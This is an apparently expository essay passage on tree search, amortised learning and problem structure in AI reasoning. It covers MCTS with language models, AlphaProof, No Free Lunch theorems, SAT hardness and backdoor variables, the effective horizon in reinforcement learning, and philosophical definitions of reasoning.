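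Suppose a reasoning step is 20 tokens long and two samples of it have a 70% chance of agreeing at each token, given that they have agreed so far. Only about one pair in 1,250 matches completely, so a search that samples a new step on every visit will visit almost every branch just once. If success and failure are equally likely, the result of one visit has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 85 visits, the number the favoured move received in the earlier three-move example, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.05.

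A program can force repeat visits by sampling a few steps at each state and searching only among those. But if a good step has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample, four samples will miss it 66% of the time, and searching longer among those four won't find it.

The samples may also be less varied than they look, because two branches can differ in every word and still express the same idea. A program that compares only the words can't merge such branches, so it spends compute on both. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) examines this redundancy by comparing the meanings of the continuations in a search on GSM8K, where each step is a line of text or a fixed number of tokens.

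The other difficulty is valuing unfinished answers. One method is to complete the answer many times and count how often the result is correct. Estimating a success rate near one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 completions. If each is 1,000 tokens long, valuing a single unfinished answer takes 100,000 tokens. A trained value network needs far less computation, but a search will favour the steps that the network overrates.

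DeepSeek's report on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, describes running into both problems when trying to train a model with MCTS in the style of AlphaZero. To keep the tree manageable, the developers limited how many continuations each node could have, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model good enough to guide the search, so repeated rounds of searching and retraining did not keep improving the results. They concluded that MCTS could still help when a model is answering questions, if paired with a ready-made value model. They trained R1 with reinforcement learning on whole answers instead.

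### Search written out in a chain of thought

A language model can also carry out a search in the text it generates. It tries a step, detects that the step fails, then goes back and tries another. The chain of thought is then a search tree written out as a sequence, although no separate program maintains the tree.

Gandhi and colleagues trained language models to search in *Stream of Search* (2024). They used Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 in which the player combines several numbers to reach a target. They ran ordinary search programs on many puzzles, wrote out everything the programs did, including the dead ends, and trained a language model on the result. It solved more puzzles than a model trained only on the correct solutions. However, an exhaustive search can produce more text than a language model can take in. According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via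 Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues therefore used heuristics to keep the searches short, so the searches solved fewer puzzles.

Written search may have an advantage over an external tree because the language model can read the whole search so far, whereas a program such as RAP usually shows it only the current branch. The model could then avoid branches similar to those that have already failed. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, benefits from this. They used Blocks World with up to ten blocks, routes through a 10×10 grid with obstacles, and Sokoban levels with two boxes.

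In the written version, the model learned to write a line for every state it explored, with the action and the resulting state. In the external version, a program ran best-first search, and the same language model scored each possible move using only the current state and the goal. Both versions first learned from example searches and then trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward, which favours short searches. A correct solution earns about 0.95 after 10 explored states and about 0.80 after 50.

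Kang and colleagues also tried a written version with pointers. Each state gets a number, and each new line begins with the number of the state it continues from. Without pointers, the model has to infer from context which state it has returned to. The table gives the share of puzzles solved, followed by the average number of states explored.

| Method | Blocks World | Navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
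| External best-first search | 99.8%, 8.6 | 100%, 17.0 | 99.1%, 64.1 |
| Written search | 97.3%, 8.3 | 94.9%, 14.8 | 85.9%, 63.5 |
| Written search with pointers | 100%, 7.3 | 100%, 14.3 | 89.6%, 52.8 |
| Written search with pointers, illegal moves blocked | – | – | 98.9%, 54.7 |

The written version without pointers solved fewer puzzles than the external search on every task, so reading the whole search was not enough on its own. Many of its failures were bookkeeping errors. In 71% of the Sokoban puzzles and 94% of the Navigation puzzles it got wrong, the search had already found a solution, but the model wrote out the plan incorrectly.

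With pointers, the written search matched the external one on the two easier tasks and explored fewer states. The remaining gap in Sokoban seems to come mostly from mistakes about the rules, because it nearly disappeared when a program blocked illegal moves. With those moves blocked, the written search explored about 15% fewer states than the external one, a difference of a little under two standard errors. The model may be using information from other branches, as Kang and colleagues hoped.

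These puzzles have compact states that are easy to number, but in a mathematical argument it is often unclear which earlier point a new idea continues from. Kang and colleagues also tested only one very small model, and larger models may be better at keeping track of a search without pointers.

### AlphaProof and formal proof

Mathematics also has exact rules when the proofs are written for a computer. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a state is a list of statements that remain to be proved. An action is a tactic, a short command that might split a statement into cases or apply a known theorem. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the exact list of statements that remain. Two tactics that leave the same list lead to the same state, however different they look, so a search can merge their branches.

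AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A language model proposes tactics, a tree search explores them, and the proofs the search finds become training data. Lean accepts only complete and valid proofs, so training never rewards a wrong argument that happens to reach the right answer, whereas RLVR with numerical answers can.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and their combined score matched that of a silver medallist. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

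AlphaProof also kept training during the competition. It generated variations of the problem it was working on, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs until it could solve the original. This is amortisation on a very small scale, since the network trains on a family of problems to solve one of them.

Even with an exact checker, AlphaProof needs a learned estimate of its progress, because Lean shows what remains to be proved but not how hard it will be. The search also depends on the language model to suggest useful tactics, because there are endlessly many possible ones. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the same competition with proofs in ordinary language, so formal proof isn't the only way to reach this level. Google DeepMind's system still explored several solutions in parallel.

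The software library *TreeThink* (2026) makes this kind of search easier to set up by connecting language models and tree search to Lean and two similar proof systems, Rocq and Isabelle.

### When search helps a trained language model

Reinforcement learning makes a language model harder to improve by search, because the search has to make better choices than a stronger policy. Suppose a solution requires ten decisions and the trained policy makes each one correctly 90% of the time. It solves the problem in about 35% of attempts. A search that follows a scorer with 80% accuracy would succeed only 11% of the time, while one that follows a scorer with 95% accuracy would succeed 60% of the time. The weaker scorer might have helped before training, when the policy was right less often. A search that also uses the policy's probabilities, as MuZero's does through its prior, is less likely to make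 results worse.

Search therefore helps most when something outside the policy is more reliable than the policy, such as a checker in formal proof or a set of tests in programming. In Sokoban, using the rules to block illegal moves raised an RL-trained model's success rate from 89.6% to 98.9% without an external search tree, so part of the improvement people credit to tree search may come from exact rules.

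Without a checker, the scorer is usually a language model judging its own work or another's. A model may judge answers better than it writes them, since recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding one. But then sampling several complete answers and comparing them is a strong alternative to tree search, as the GSM8K results for RAP suggest, and it doesn't require scoring unfinished arguments. An external tree can add even less when the model already backtracks in its chain of thought. To measure what the tree itself contributes, researchers would have to compare tree search, independent sampling and longer chains of thought using the same trained model, checker and amount of computation.

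## How the structure of a problem space limits search and learning

Whether search or a trained policy works well depends as much on the problem as on the method. Mathematicians later turned Newell and Simon's point about randomly scattered solutions into a theorem. The ways real problems depart from the theorem's assumptions help explain which of them are hard.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. In their setting, a problem is a function f that gives a score to every candidate in a finite set. A search method picks a candidate, sees its score, and uses the scores so far to pick another. If d is the sequence of scores from the first m evaluations, then for any two methods a₁ and a₂

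Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible function. Someone looking for the highest score does no better by climbing towards higher scores than by moving towards lower ones.

Suppose, for example, that there are four candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, so 16 functions could assign their scores. After a method has tried two candidates, four functions remain possible, whatever the scores were. Each untried candidate scores 1 in exactly two of those four, so the scores so far contain no information about the rest.

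If a three-digit lock gives no sign that a combination is partly correct, opening it takes 500.5 tries on average, in whatever order one tries the 1,000 combinations. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the general formula, (N + 1)/(n + 1) tries for N candidates of which n are good. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit, one can solve each dial separately, which takes 5.5 tries per dial on average and 16.5 for the whole lock, although the number of combinations is the same.

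The No Free Lunch theorem counts only distinct evaluations and ignores computing time. It also treats the function as a black box, which excludes branch and bound, a method that discards unfinished solutions based on the objective value they have already accumulated. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) adds that revisiting candidates also breaks the theorem's conditions.

The theorem's most important assumption is that every function is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version that applies to smaller sets of equally likely functions. All methods tie on such a set if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives a function in the set. The set of all three-digit locks passes this test, but very few sets do. With eight candidates that each score 0 or 1, only 511 of about 10⁷⁷ sets pass. A set fails if neighbouring candidates can never differ by the full range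 of scores, because a shuffle could give two neighbours the best and worst scores.

Wolpert and Macready agree that real problems aren't uniformly random, but say this alone doesn't justify any particular method. Someone who knows only that a problem has some structure has no reason to prefer hill climbing to hill descending. The method has to fit the structure, so its designer must know something about what the structure is.

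A learner also relies on structure. Almost all possible functions have no program much shorter than a full list of their values. Fewer than one in a million have a program more than 20 bits shorter than that list. By contrast, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that real datasets are highly compressible and that neural networks prefer simple functions. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proposes weighting functions as if a random computer program had generated them, rather than equally, which gives structured functions much more weight.

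This doesn't fully explain why learning works. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. Some of the simplicity may also come from how people collect and classify data rather than from the world itself. The same is probably true of competition problems, which people choose partly because somebody can solve them.

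### Effective branching and subgoals

A puzzle with ten choices at every step and a solution 20 steps long has 10²⁰ possible sequences of moves. A program that checked a million per second would need about three million years to check them all. If a heuristic discards enough choices that the search grows only as fast as a tree with 1.5 branches per state, the program has to check about 3,300 sequences. The effective branching factor of this search is 1.5. It can be calculated after a search as the dth root of the number of leaves the program reached at depth d. Small differences in this factor matter, since at depth 20 a factor of 1.6 gives about 12,000 leaves and a factor of 2 gives about a million.

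Subgoals can shrink the search almost as much. If the solution passes through four independent subgoals, each five steps from the last, the program can search for them one at a time. It then has to try 4 × 10⁵ = 400,000 sequences, or about 30 if it also has the heuristic.

These figures assume that the program knows the subgoals. If it has to choose from ten possible subgoals at each stage, it may need to search for up to 11,110 connections between them, which means trying about 1.1 billion sequences. That is still a tiny fraction of 10²⁰. But if reaching one subgoal in the wrong way blocks the next, the program has to go back and try other ways, and in the worst case the saving disappears.

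### Dead ends, reversible moves and repeated states

A player can undo any mistake in the Tower of Hanoi, but not every mistake in Sokoban. If each step carries a 5% risk of a fatal mistake, a policy that can't look ahead gets through 20 steps 36% of the time and through 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. Search can back out of a dead end in simulation, but it may waste a lot of computation before it detects one.

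Reversible moves also let a program search from both ends. Given the final state, it can search ten steps forwards and ten steps backwards and meet in the middle. It then checks about 2 × 10¹⁰ sequences instead of 10²⁰.

When moves are reversible, learners can get training examples by working backward from a solution. In *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024) trained some of their Rubik's Cube programs on random scrambles of a solved cube, played in reverse. They also tried PPO, a policy gradient method, without such examples. It made no progress because it never reached the solved state, one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible states, and so never received a reward.

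Repeated states make the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi easy to search, and they also help learning. In a city grid, a destination ten blocks east and ten blocks north can be reached by 184,756 shortest routes, but these routes pass through only 121 crossings. A policy needs to store only one good direction for each crossing.

Early feedback can reduce search even more. A program with ten choices per step would need at most 200 tries to find a 20-step solution if it found out immediately whether each choice was right, but it might need 10²⁰ if it learned only whether the whole sequence was right.

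### Hardness peaks and backdoors

The size of a search space is a poor guide to how hard it is to search, as the satisfiability problem (SAT) shows. The task is to set each variable to true or false so that all the given conditions, called clauses, hold. In 3-SAT, a common version, each clause lists three variables with a value for each, and holds if at least one variable has its listed value.

Computer scientists in the early 1990s generated random 3-SAT problems and varied the number of clauses per variable. With few clauses, nearly every problem has a solution and solvers find one quickly. With many clauses, almost no problem has a solution and solvers run into contradictions fairly early. The hardest problems are in between, at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where roughly half have a solution. Near this ratio, a solver often makes many choices before a contradiction shows that an early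 one was wrong.

In random 3-SAT, a random setting of the variables satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, so a problem with n variables and m clauses has on average 2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ solutions. Problems with 100 variables all have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, but the average number of solutions falls from about 5 × 10¹² at three clauses per variable to about 0.00002 at six. At 4.27 clauses per variable, many problems have no solution, but the average is still about 220,000 because a minority have huge numbers of solutions.

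Solvers handle some industrial problems with many thousands of variables more easily than random problems with a few hundred. In 2003, Williams, Gomes and Selman proposed that this is because the industrial problems have small backdoors. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once set correctly, leaves a problem that a fast, simple procedure can finish. In one logistics planning problem with nearly 7,000 variables, they found a backdoor of only 12. Those 12 variables have 4,096 possible settings, which a computer can check easily.

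The solver still has to find the backdoor. There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 7,000, so a small backdoor is useful only if the solver has some way to narrow the choices. Solvers have rules for choosing which variable to set next, and they often restart with a different random choice in case it leads to a backdoor sooner. A network trained on many similar problems could help by predicting which variables matter. It wouldn't need to predict their values, because the search could try every combination.

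### The effective horizon

Some reinforcement learning problems are also much easier than their size suggests. A program that explores at random may need exponentially more attempts as the task gets longer, yet such programs often learn quickly. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a property that separates the easy cases from the hard ones in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*.

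Their measure comes from a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step, it tries every sequence of k actions. It follows each sequence with random actions until the end of the task, repeats this m times, and averages the total rewards. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With A possible actions and T steps, this takes T² · Aᵏ · m steps of experience. Laidlaw and colleagues define

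H_k = k + log_A m_k

where m_k is the smallest number of repetitions for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The effective horizon H is the smallest H_k for any k, so the total experience needed is T² · Aᴴ.

Suppose there are four actions, and GORP needs 64 repetitions when it looks one action ahead but only four when it looks two ahead. Then H₁ = 1 + 3 = 4 and H₂ = 2 + 1 = 3. If looking further ahead doesn't help, the effective horizon is 3, and a 100-step task takes 640,000 steps of experience.

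The mountain race that Karwowski and Douglas describe shows why looking one action ahead may not be enough. When choices are random, the ridge route succeeds half the time and the forest route three quarters of the time. With k = 1, GORP therefore chooses the forest, however many attempts it averages. With k = 2, it tries both branches of the fork on the ridge, finds the one that always succeeds, and chooses the ridge.

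The effective horizon is about as long as the task if only one full sequence of actions earns a reward. It is short if the program earns a point for every correct action until its first mistake, and just as short if the program receives all those points at the end. Late feedback is therefore no obstacle in this example, as long as a partly correct attempt scores more than a completely wrong one.

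RLVR usually rewards only a correct final answer, which resembles the hard case. But the definition allows policies other than the random one, and a base model solves some problems far more often than a random policy would.

### How well the effective horizon predicts learning

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 environments without randomness: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 small grid worlds. They shortened some of the tasks so that a program could list every state, though the largest had tens of millions of states. They trained PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, for five million steps on each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

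In 104 of the environments, an agent can play perfectly by always choosing the action that would give the best average result if all later actions were random. PPO solved 77% of these environments and 29% of the others.

The table compares predictions of how much experience each algorithm needs. The effective planning window is an older measure that ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. The typical error is the median factor by which the prediction for PPO was too high or too low.

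| Predictor | Correlation with PPO | Correlation with DQN | Typical error for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the task's length | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |
| Result of the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The effective horizon predicts which environments need more experience about as well as one algorithm's results predict this for the other, but it is much less accurate about how much they need. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives an upper limit of about 180 million training steps. Both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million, while the worst-case figure is about 10²⁵.

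The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would succeed at all, compared with 75% for the planning window. For DQN, the two measures were almost equally accurate, at 86% and 85%. When Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds, the effective horizon predicted the change in learning speed better than the planning window for PPO (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20) but worse for DQN (0.35 against 0.70).

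Calculating these predictions requires a full table of states and rewards, which nobody has for a large new problem. The measure also doesn't account for generalisation, so it can't show when experience in one state will help in a similar one.

### Environments with randomness

GORP repeats fixed sequences of actions, which fails when the same actions can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) replaced GORP's averages with a neural network in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. Their algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random and trains the network to predict the total reward that follows each action. It then applies the Bellman equation a few times, which serves as a short look-ahead.

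The corresponding stochastic effective horizon is the smallest value, over k, of

k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)

Here Δ_k is the smallest gap in estimated value between the best action and the next best in any state, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With four actions, k = 1 and a gap of 0.1, this gives about 4.3. Halving the gap adds 1, because telling the two actions apart then takes four times as much data.

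The tests used the same 155 environments, with a 25% chance at every step that the previous action would repeat. PPO solved 96 of them, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. Since SQIRL can succeed only where random exploration and a short look-ahead are enough, PPO and DQN probably benefit from the same structure. However, the researchers tuned SQIRL's look-ahead and amount of data separately for each environment, so the results are weak evidence of how practical it is.

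### When subgoals help

The arithmetic of subgoals holds only if a program can find good ones. Zawalski and colleagues compared two methods that search over learned subgoals with three that search over single actions: best-first search, A* (which also accounts for the distance travelled) and MCTS. They tested them on the Rubik's Cube, Sokoban, sliding-tile puzzles and proofs of inequalities. All the methods learned from about 500,000 example solutions per problem and used the same value function. The researchers counted every state a program visited, including those between subgoals, which some earlier studies had left out.

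When all the examples for the Rubik's Cube or the tile puzzles came from one solver, searching over subgoals did about as well as searching without them. It did much better when the examples came from several solvers with different styles. The value function estimates how many steps remain, and it gets conflicting examples when some solvers take short routes and others take long ones.

Subgoals make errors in distance estimates less harmful. A single good move shortens the true distance by one step, which is hard to detect when estimates can be off by up to 20 steps in either direction. A good subgoal eight steps away shortens it by eight. For a search that considers three options at a time, Zawalski and colleagues calculate average progress of 0.025 steps per action with single moves and 0.175 with eight-step subgoals. With perfect estimates, single moves and subgoals make similar progress.

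Subgoals also helped when there were many similar actions. When the researchers gave the Rubik's Cube programs 100 copies of every move, the success rates of the single-action searches fell below 35%, while the subgoal methods did about as well as before. A single-action search considers only the moves that its policy ranks highest, and these may all be copies of the same move.

In Sokoban, the subgoal methods reached fewer dead ends:

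| Method | Share of dead ends in the search |
|---|---|
| MCTS | 22.0% |
| Best-first search | 18.5% |
| A* | 13.7% |
| Subgoals four steps away | 12.7% |
| Subgoals eight steps away | 10.0% |
| Subgoals at varying distances | 8.9% |

The training data helps explain this. Every example ended in success, so the data contained no dead ends from which the value function could learn to assign low scores. The policy and the subgoal generator learned only from moves that led to the goal, so they seldom propose moves that lead to dead ends.

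Longer subgoals aren't always better. On unfamiliar Sokoban layouts, the performance of the version that had done well with eight-step subgoals collapsed, probably because it proposed states that the player couldn't reach, whereas a single legal move is always possible. Two other subgoal methods mostly failed to solve the problems within a reasonable budget, so the advantage of subgoals depends on how a method generates them.

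### Structure that value learning misses

A problem can break into easy parts without the learner benefiting. In *Counterexamples to RL approaches blending search and learning for problem-solving*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers prove this for a method that learns values with the Bellman equation. They combine K separate SAT problems, each with K variables, into one that has a solution only if every part does. The program first sets one variable from each part, and each of these variables has only one correct value.

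The value of an unfinished solution is 1 if it can still succeed and 0 if it can't. One wrong choice among the first K makes the value 0, which doesn't show which choice was wrong. If nothing the program learned beforehand favours either setting of a variable, it has to guess all K settings correctly at once. Pinon and colleagues prove that this takes at least 2ᴷ⁻¹ attempts on average. For 30 problems with 30 variables each, that is more than 500 million. Solving the problems separately would take at most two tries for the first variable of each, or 60 in total, plus the work on the remaining variables.

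Modern SAT solvers avoid this difficulty by working out which choices caused a contradiction and adding a clause that rules out that combination in future. They therefore don't attribute a contradiction in one part of the problem to choices in the others.

Pinon and colleagues construct similar examples for two other methods. Hindsight experience replay learns how to reach whatever states its failed attempts reached, but in their example this provides no more useful feedback than ordinary value learning. The other method, from theorem proving, splits a theorem into smaller statements and learns to estimate which of them it can prove.

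The theorem about values covers a simplified algorithm that starts with a set of possible value functions and eliminates the inconsistent ones. Pinon and colleagues believe the limitation extends to PPO, deep Q-learning and AlphaZero, but they haven't proved it. The limitation also depends on the reward. If the program received a point for each part it solved, it could improve one part at a time, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' easy example. A network trained on similar SAT problems might also favour the right values from the start.

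### Why search and learning need different structure

Search needs structure within a single problem, such as moves it can undo, states that recur or contradictions that appear early. Amortisation also needs structure across problems, because a stored policy is useful only if what worked before works again. A random SAT problem with 30 variables is easy for a solver, but a policy trained on thousands of them can't learn whether variable 7 should be true in the next one. It can learn at most a general method, such as setting the variables that appear in the most clauses first.

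The Rubik's Cube has plenty of structure that a search can use, including reversible moves and a known final state. PPO couldn't use any of it when its only reward came from solving the cube. Reversing scrambles turns that structure into training examples, but a person had to come up with this method.

Learning can also succeed where a limited search fails. If a program receives all its points at the end of a 50-step task, a search that looks ten steps ahead and has no value function gives all its options the same value. Averaging the scores of complete random attempts can reveal the best action, and a network can store the result. The chess fortress that a Leela network saved without search is a similar case.

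A policy that always plays its top choice should also perform nearly as well with 100 copies of each move, because every copy has the same effect. Tree search performs worse because it uses computation to explore alternatives that turn out to be the same.

### Varying the size of problems for language models

Tests of language models often make problems harder by making them bigger, which can change several kinds of structure at once. In *Step-by-Step Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) take a more systematic approach, generating tasks such as routing, scheduling and assigning people to roles, with a parameter α that controls their complexity. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, α can be the number of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips and 20 allow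 about 6 × 10¹⁶, but a program can still check the length of any one trip almost instantly.

They also prove a limit on how often any solver can find the best answer. If the best answer is equally likely to be any of N possibilities, and the solver has gained I bits of information about it, then

P(success) ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ N

With about a million possibilities, log₂ N is 20, so succeeding half the time requires at least 9 bits. With about a trillion, it requires at least 19. A larger space therefore needs either more tests or more informative ones. An ordinary three-digit lock provides only about 0.011 bits per try, much less than the lock that clicks. Dwarkesh Patel gives a similar example of a task solved once in 1,000 attempts.

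To measure the efficiency of a search, Astorga and colleagues define an empirical effective branching factor. If a search with a budget of B attempts finds a good enough solution with probability p_hit, then

b_eff = 1 / (1 − (1 − p_hit)^(1/B))

A search that succeeds half the time with 100 attempts has a b_eff of about 145, meaning it does as well as 100 independent guesses that each have a 1 in 145 chance of success. This number describes the whole search, while the usual effective branching factor describes a single step. If a model has learned something useful about the structure, its b_eff should be lower than that of an untrained model on the same tasks.

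Astorga and colleagues' search uses the structure of the tasks in two ways. A checker removes steps that break the rules, and a parser converts the text of each step into a definite action, so that different wordings of the same action become one branch. The parser avoids a major difficulty of tree search over text, but only because a program can recognise the actions in these tasks. The language model then trains on the best solutions the search found. When a fast solver is available, it can instead score each proposed step by the best result still possible afterwards, which gives the model feedback before it finishes a solution. They report that training on these tasks improves the model's step-by-step optimisation.

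Increasing the number of cities mainly tests the effect of size. A test using random SAT problems could keep the number of variables at 50 while raising the number of clauses per variable from 3 to 4.3 and then to 6. If a language model did worst at 4.3 and better again at 6, problem length couldn't explain its failures, because the problems at 6 are the longest. The model would have to give a solution or a proof that none exists. Otherwise it could do well at 3 and 6 by counting clauses and guessing whether a solution exists.

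## What makes a model a reasoner

A language model can often guess correctly from the number of clauses whether a SAT problem has a solution, but few people would call that reasoning. What more the model would need to do depends on the definition of reasoning, and computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several that conflict even on simple cases.

### The argument from search

The claim that searching over a learned model is reasoning rests on a short argument:

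1. A system reasons if it reaches a conclusion by working out the consequences of what it knows, instead of recalling the answer.
2. A system that searches over a learned model works out the consequences of possible actions.
3. So a system that searches over a learned model reasons.

The conclusion follows, and the second premise is hard to deny, although the consequences may be incomplete. MuZero's value-equivalent model, for example, predicts rewards and values but not the next board. Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. The argument doesn't support the converse, that a system that doesn't search isn't reasoning, though many people believe that too.

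The idea is much older than computers. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) quote John Locke, who wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it has to use other ideas to find the connection it searches for, and that we call this reasoning. They find a similar contrast in Aristotle and Descartes between grasping something immediately and demonstrating it step by step. Newell and Simon's heuristic search hypothesis made the idea precise enough to program.

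### How researchers define reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as search, but in a broader sense than usual. Under their formal definition, a system moves through a sequence of states, with each state determining the next step, and stops when a test on the current state succeeds. The system doesn't have to compare alternatives. A program that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops at 1 fits this definition, yet it isn't obviously reasoning. Its next step and its stopping point both depend on the current number, so it takes 8 steps from 6 and 16 steps from 7. A chess program that always runs exactly 400 simulations doesn't fit, because its stopping point is fixed in advance.

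*From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (Bottou, 2011) suggests that reasoning is "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". One of Bottou's examples is a program that recognises faces. Labelled photographs of each person are scarce, but it is easy to collect pairs of faces from the same picture, which probably belong to different people. Developers can train one network to describe faces and another to compare the descriptions, then reuse the first network in a program that names people. For Bottou, recombining trained parts is already a rudimentary form of reasoning, and it involves no search through alternatives. He hopes that this kind of informal reasoning can avoid the enormous searches that formal logic often requires. He accepts that his very broad definition covers even astrology, which has rules for combining its supposed knowledge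 but predicts badly.

Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI reasoning?*, a position paper from the ICML conference, define reasoning as a process of selecting and applying rules that update beliefs. At step t the reasoner has beliefs Bₜ, evidence Eₜ and a set of rules Rₜ. It picks a rule r from the set it already has and applies it:

Bₜ = r(Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ)

A stopping rule, which can encode the goal, ends the reasoning process. According to Lawrence and Maasch, a step is valid if it applies one of the rules exactly, and sound if all the premises are also true. The reasoner can select rules in any way, even at random, without affecting validity. Rules can be learned, a policy can count as a rule, and a single step is enough for reasoning. It seems to follow that a chess network that picks a move in one pass is reasoning, if only minimally, though people who identify reasoning with search would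 reject that.

Philosophers tend to require more for inference than one thought causing another. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, considers someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and infers that the streets are wet. He contrasts this with a habitually depressed person whose thought that he is having fun may regularly cause the thought that there is much suffering in the world, though he doesn't infer one from the other. Boghossian therefore proposes the Taking Condition, under which a thinker infers a conclusion only if he takes the premises to support it and draws it for that reason.

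The condition explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person can't see that without a proof. A network that correctly labelled the theorem "true" in one pass wouldn't be inferring it either, unless something in the network amounted to seeing that the axioms support it.

It is hard to say what taking consists of. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, young children may lack the necessary concepts, although they seem to reason when they play hide-and-seek. If the belief becomes another premise, the thinker needs a further belief that the larger set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) argues for a less demanding account, in which a mind takes its premises to support its conclusion,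 at least implicitly, if rules built into its architecture guide the move from one sentence-like representation to another. A machine could meet that condition more easily.

Boghossian also limits his account to conscious reasoning about what to believe, not reasoning about what to do. Much of the work on search concerns choosing actions, but a search also produces beliefs, such as the belief that a certain move wins. Wright (2012) points out that people infer from suppositions as well as beliefs, and may suppose something they think is false. A chess player infers from a supposition when she supposes she sacrifices a rook and works out what would follow.

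### Route planners and chess programs

A route planner has learned driving times from past traffic. The direct road to the station takes 30 minutes, the road to the bridge takes 12, and the road from the bridge to the station takes 10. The program compares the routes and recommends going by the bridge, which takes 22 minutes, although nobody in its data has driven that whole route. It has searched over a learned model and worked out an answer that wasn't stored anywhere. This counts as reasoning under Bottou's definition and under Lawrence and Maasch's, but not under Boghossian's.

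Many people would hesitate too. The program can't ask whether its driving times are out of date, so if the bridge closed this morning and the data hasn't been updated, it will still send drivers across it. Boghossian quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that robots can't reason because they can't ask themselves how propositions are related, for instance whether two of them are consistent. Since Pettit wrote this in 2007, language models have begun to write out such questions in their chains of thought, though it is debatable whether writing a question counts as asking it of oneself.

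But a person can reason from a premise she never thinks to question. If she adds up the driving times on paper, she is reasoning about the route even if she wrongly assumes that the bridge is open. It seems more natural to say that the route planner reasons about a very narrow subject than that it doesn't reason. We can therefore still claim that search is sufficient for reasoning, but being a reasoner becomes much less impressive.

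The argument doesn't cover a brute-force chess program such as Deep Blue, which searches over rules that its programmers supplied. But it would be odd if MuZero reasoned because it had learned its model and AlphaZero didn't because it was given the exact rules. The two play board games about equally well with nearly the same search. Whether a program learned its model affects how much of its knowledge is its own, but doesn't seem to affect whether it works out consequences.

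### A checkmate found by adding constraints

The forum post *Reasoning is not search* challenges the converse claim with a combination from its author's online chess game. The author was behind in material and short of time, but had two pieces aimed at the pawn on g2, in front of the white king. White could soon block the attack by moving a bishop to g3, so the author had to act at once.

Moving the rook on d5 would open a line for the bishop behind it. Only three rook moves prevent White from giving check with the queen on h3 and then playing the bishop to g3. If the rook went to d7, White could still escape by trading the queen for a rook and a bishop. The author therefore moved it to h5, where the white queen captured it. The author doesn't explain what was wrong with the third move, to d3.

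From then on, the author gave check on every move. The other rook took the pawn on g2 and drove the king into the corner. Moving this rook away would uncover a check from the bishop, but White could usually block it by advancing a pawn to f3. The rook captured that pawn and returned to g2 with another check. Now White could block only with a rook on f3, protected by the queen on h5. Moving the rook to g4 cut off the queen's protection. White blocked anyway, and the bishop captured the rook with checkmate.

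The author was struck by how little tree search this took. Asking at each point what a good move would have to achieve left very few candidates. The combination is 11 moves long, counting both sides. With about 35 legal moves per position, a full tree of that depth would have about 10¹⁷ leaves.

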